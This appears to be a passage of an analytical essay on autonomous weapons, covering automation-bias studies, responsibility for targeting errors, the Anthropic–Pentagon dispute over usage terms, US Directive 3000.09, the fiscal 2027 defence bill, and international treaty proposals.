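Brose wants each person to supervise more machines, which would leave less time for each decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that one supervisor oversees 20 systems and each flags a target every five minutes. The supervisor would have an average of 15 seconds for each decision, and less when flags arrived in bunches. An eight-hour shift would bring 1,920 decisions, and if 1 per cent of the flags were wrong, the supervisor would have to spot about 19 mistakes. With the three to five aircraft per pilot that Brose described, the same rate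 would leave 60 to 100 seconds for each decision.

How people decide in so little time depends on the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

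In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that the rates when the AI was wrong were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when they learned that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

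This is encouraging for Brose, who expects trust to follow from testing. But the cadets had a clear picture and a simple rule, and no lives were at stake. The study also tested only whether automation bias led them to follow bad advice, not whether it led them to overlook a danger because the machine had raised no alarm.

An earlier experiment had a much worse result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated series of drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it had been. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time,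 and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to model real targeting procedures, but comparing it with Kahn's experiment is useful. Kahn's participants could check the advice against evidence in front of them, while Holbrook's had only a shaky memory. A supervisor who sees a blurred image of a lorry labelled "launcher, 94 per cent" is closer to Holbrook's participants. More time would help, but so would an independent source of information, such as a second sensor or a report from someone nearby.

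People also reject good advice. In the easier rounds of the West Point study, cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. Such distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew, under great stress, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Telling operators to be more sceptical therefore won't cure automation bias, because they need to know when to be sceptical.

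Rubber-stamping also makes blame look easier to assign than it is, because the log shows that the supervisor approved the strike. Devitt calls such a person a "cooked apple", a good soldier whose role in the system leaves him too little awareness or power to be responsible for its failures. If a unit gives one person 20 systems to supervise and 15 seconds to decide, most of the blame for a missed error belongs to whoever set up the work that way.

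### The builder's share

The manufacturer may be partly to blame. Brose's rule is that a company must either accept the government's decisions or walk away. Under that rule Anduril, for example, could not supply weapons on condition that the military never fired them in Yemen or gave them to Israel. He told Douthat that such decisions should stay with the American people and their elected representatives.

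Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested that principle in early 2026. It already supplied the Pentagon, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement refusing to drop the two exceptions. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he said that the leading AI models at the time were not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to help improve them.

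The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. He added that it would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. A day later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step meant to keep its models out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

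Brose said that Anthropic had gone wrong, though there was "plenty of blame to go around". His examples of a supplier's veto don't fit the case very well. Whether to fight in Yemen is a political decision on which a weapons maker has no special knowledge, but a model's maker may know more than anyone about the technical question of whether it is reliable enough to choose targets. The surveillance exception is different, since it rested mainly on civil liberties. The Pentagon also had a good point. Somebody has to decide whether 20 drones with one hurried supervisor count as "fully autonomous", and if the supplier decides that in the middle of a war, it has something close to the veto that Brose fears.

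Brose also called a company's decision not to work for the government "absolutely ethically supportable". That view is hard to reconcile with punishing a company for declining part of the work. He did not discuss the designation in the interview.

Even without a veto, a builder has the knowledge and influence that responsibility depends on. Anduril trains its systems, tests them and sees how they fail. According to Sparrow, a manufacturer passes responsibility for a known weakness to the buyer only by making that weakness clear. So the manufacturer owes the military a frank account of what its weapons get wrong, even if it loses a sale, and it should refuse to deliver a weapon it knows is unfit. Brose's rule permits all of this, but he emphasized what builders may not do.

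Brose also has a commercial interest in this position. A promise never to interfere appeals to a customer as powerful as the Pentagon, and it lets Anduril treat the use of its weapons as someone else's responsibility. Anthropic has an interest as well, since a reputation for caution helps it win customers and staff. Neither interest refutes an argument, including the argument that elected officials should decide how a country fights. But Brose described Anduril building weapons at its own expense, before those officials had decided what they wanted, and telling the government, "You probably wouldn't have come up with this on your own". A company that offers officials new kinds of weapons shares some responsibility for the ones they choose.

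## US policy and proposals to ban or restrict autonomous weapons

US officials choose autonomous weapons under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a November 2012 directive of the same name.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense counts any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets as autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

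That last rule matters for Brose, who may believe that a human chooses the target by approving a whole class of objects in advance. Under the directive, a drone that destroys whatever matches the description of a launcher is autonomous, however precise the description. If an operator picks out a specific launcher and the software only tracks it and guides the missile, the drone is semi-autonomous. Anduril's robotic wingmen could be either, depending on whether the pilot selects each target or only watches and can call off an attack.

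Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of 2012. CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been very significant.

This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. It is a rule about design, and a commander can exercise judgement before the launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The directive doesn't ban weapons that attack without further input, since it explains how to get permission for them. Further input from an operator is a fallback. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request that input,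 so a drone that has lost its radio link must stop.

The testing rules are more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also show that they can quickly reprogram its AI with new data. Later changes require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, which partly answers the worry about drones that engineers retrain every few weeks. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. Under it, a senior official is responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and developers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Neither the Pentagon nor Brose has said publicly how reliable a weapon must be.

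Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers consider, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the operators' training, and whether operators can readily switch functions off. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages. A new version must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

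Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles or staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which probably includes Anduril's jammer.

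These exemptions roughly follow Brose's distinction between defence and attack. The human-judgement standard and the testing rules still apply to exempt weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the most troubling. Under the directive, an operator who has 15 seconds to accept each target the software proposes has still "selected" it, so the system can avoid senior review even if the software does nearly all the choosing.

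### Brose's summary of it

Brose told Douthat that the policy was "a very serious document" but also "quite broad", which he thought was right. When Douthat pressed him on its contents, he replied that its omissions were more important. It does not forbid automating the kill chain or building a lethal autonomous weapon. When Douthat asked whether that meant the military was allowed to build one, Brose said, "You're not not allowed to do that."

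He is right about this, but he left out most of what the directive does say, including the human-judgement standard, the two senior approvals, the limits on time and area, and the new review after a major change. He said that every new technology goes through training and testing, and he expected highly autonomous systems to be "no different". US policy does treat them differently, because it requires the senior approvals on top of the ordinary rules for acquiring weapons. Mentioning these approvals would have strengthened his claim that the Pentagon does not throw unproven technology "willy-nilly" onto the battlefield.

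He also left out the directive's weaknesses. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it also applies only to the Department of Defense. It does not cover the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies.

### The new command

The 2023 directive was still current in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that its definitions needed an update. No replacement has become public since. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive.

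In June 2026, however, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) wrote in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that its purpose is the rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a service such as the Army or Navy.

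The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo dated 30 November and reported its timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

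None of this changes the rules for using autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so it would bind the new command as well. The practical effect may still be large, because a four-star headquarters with a mission to build uncrewed forces quickly will send more weapons to the same few reviewers and will have a strong reason to ask for waivers when reviews are slow. Anduril is also close to this effort. Its co-founder Palmer Luckey will co-direct a separate Pentagon project, which Hegseth announced in the same speech, on the future of warfare and the technology the US military will need.

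### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. It would also define more specifically what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

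These would be real gains, especially the records, which could reveal that a drone had mistaken a fuel lorry for a launcher. But the draft does not appear to require a person to approve each attack. Congress would also need to specify how the supervision rule applies to drones that are meant to keep working when the enemy jams their links. They might comply because an operator can stop them in normal conditions, or fail to comply because nobody can stop them when their links are jammed.

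The draft's only categorical ban is on using AI or autonomous technology for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

The committee broadly agrees with Brose on conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill's reforms also include permission for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. The draft assigns much of the checking of these weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds. These provisions may change before Congress passes the bill.

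### Three kinds of proposal

Campaigners and governments have proposed three different kinds of international rule, though people often call all of them a ban.

A total ban would forbid any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The philosopher Peter Asaro made an influential case for one in 2012, arguing that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in the particular case. Making the machine more accurate would not remove that objection. A total ban also has practical appeal because soldiers and voters can understand it and it has no exceptions for a government to stretch. But if it covered everything the Pentagon calls autonomous, it would forbid Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships for decades. Supporters usually avoid this by excluding such defences or by banning only weapons that lack human control, which turns the proposal into one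 of the other two.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest. It would prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. For the others, it would limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, prohibit use where civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can intervene. These rules would allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles. They would also keep machines from deciding whether a particular person is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender, the task for which they are least fit.

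A requirement of human control specifies what people must do. Article 36's version would require someone who understands the weapon and its surroundings to make a legal judgement about each attack. The great advantage of such a rule is that it would cover systems that a definition of autonomous weapons misses. For example, the system whose operator has 15 seconds per target meets the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon but might well fail a test of meaningful control. The rule would also remain usable as the technology changes. But governments would have to agree on what counts as control, and they have argued about that for more than a decade.

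A treaty could combine the last two, and many governments want one that does.

### The talks in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

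The convention works by consensus, however, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at the November 2026 review conference in Geneva backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and both Russia and the United States weakened the text. The agreed text replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

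Løvold openly supports a treaty, but the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also attributed the diluted agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. In *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that delay puts civilians at risk. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute called for taking the issue elsewhere.

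One alternative is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, but it can start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of willing states could also negotiate on their own, as other groups did for landmines and cluster munitions. Either route would avoid the Russian veto, but Russia and the United States would not have to join the resulting treaty.

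### Is a ban unsophisticated?

Brose told Douthat that one side of the debate thinks the technology is so new and unprecedented that "we just have to ban it outright", a view he called unsophisticated. That criticism applies only to a total ban justified by novelty. Asaro's case does not rest on novelty, since it would be just as strong if autonomous weapons were a century old. A simple rule may also come from careful thought. The ban on chemical weapons is fairly blunt, and part of its value is that no commander has to work out when gas might be acceptable.

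Brose's criticism does not apply to the other two proposals, which take up most of the current debate. The Red Cross distinguishes between weapons by target and setting, and Brose makes a similar distinction when he calls for a higher bar for attack than for defence. Even Stop Killer Robots, which has a petition for a treaty banning killer robots, describes its policy as a call for new law to ensure human control over force. Brose would probably oppose a rule against machines that target people, given what he said about lethal autonomous weapons in declared war zones, but he would need a different argument, which he did not offer in the interview.

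### What a treaty would add

Brose's more serious claim is that Western countries, particularly the United States, have developed laws, policies and doctrine for bringing new technology into war, and that nothing about autonomous weapons is too new for these to handle. The law of war does apply to every weapon, whatever software it uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. If a drone often mistakes fuel lorries for launchers, sending it to hunt near a busy road is probably already illegal.

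But governments built that body of law partly by adding rules about particular weapons. They agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993 and blinding lasers in 1995, the second under the convention whose members are now discussing autonomous weapons. The United States joined both agreements. On a smaller scale, the Pentagon added special reviews for autonomous weapons to its ordinary procedures in 2012. The tradition Brose admires is therefore not an argument against a new treaty.

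A treaty could also settle questions that existing law leaves open, such as how long a drone may search, over how large an area, and whether one human decision can cover a week of attacks. Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this kind but lets commanders choose them. A treaty could set common limits that would bind the whole US government, including the CIA, and that a deputy secretary could not waive. A rule against machines that target people would be a larger change, because an enemy soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target today.

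Checking that countries obey would be hard. Inspectors can look for a chemical plant, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator, and an update can change that overnight. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep sealed, tamper-proof records of each attack, which investigators could open after a suspicious incident. The records in the Senate draft could serve as a starting point. Sealed records might expose a government that cheated and then allowed an inquiry, but they would do little about one that refused an inquiry or kept an operator pressing a button for show.

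### Rivals and the arms race

Some countries would also stay outside a treaty, and others might leave it. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. Governments that feel threatened by a neighbour may conclude that it is too dangerous to follow a rule the neighbour ignores.

How much a country would lose by obeying a restriction on autonomous weapons depends on the rule. A total ban could leave ships and bases exposed to massed missiles. A country would lose much less under the Red Cross's limits, because they permit air defence and some attacks on military equipment. It would often lose little by requiring a human to judge each attack, since an attacker is rarely as rushed as a crew facing incoming missiles. The greatest loss would be in long-range strikes through heavy jamming. Brose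 told Douthat that if Ukraine fired large numbers of drones deeper into Russia, it would probably have to automate more of their operation.

Brose does not base his case on what rivals will do, however. He said some people argue that adversaries will take humans out of the loop and that the United States will fall behind unless it does the same. He said there is "a degree to which that's real", but his complaint that the debate is unsophisticated and stale covered this side too.

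He is right to want more than this. A rival's advantage is a reason to build a weapon, but it does not show that the weapon is reliable or that a particular use is lawful. If it were the only consideration, the least scrupulous country would set the standard for everyone. Competition is also a reason to agree on limits, because each side would be safer if both held back. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, discussed one shared danger with 80,000 Hours. In a "flash war", machines on both sides would react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. Neither the United States nor Russia would gain from such a war, but both resisted binding rules in Geneva.
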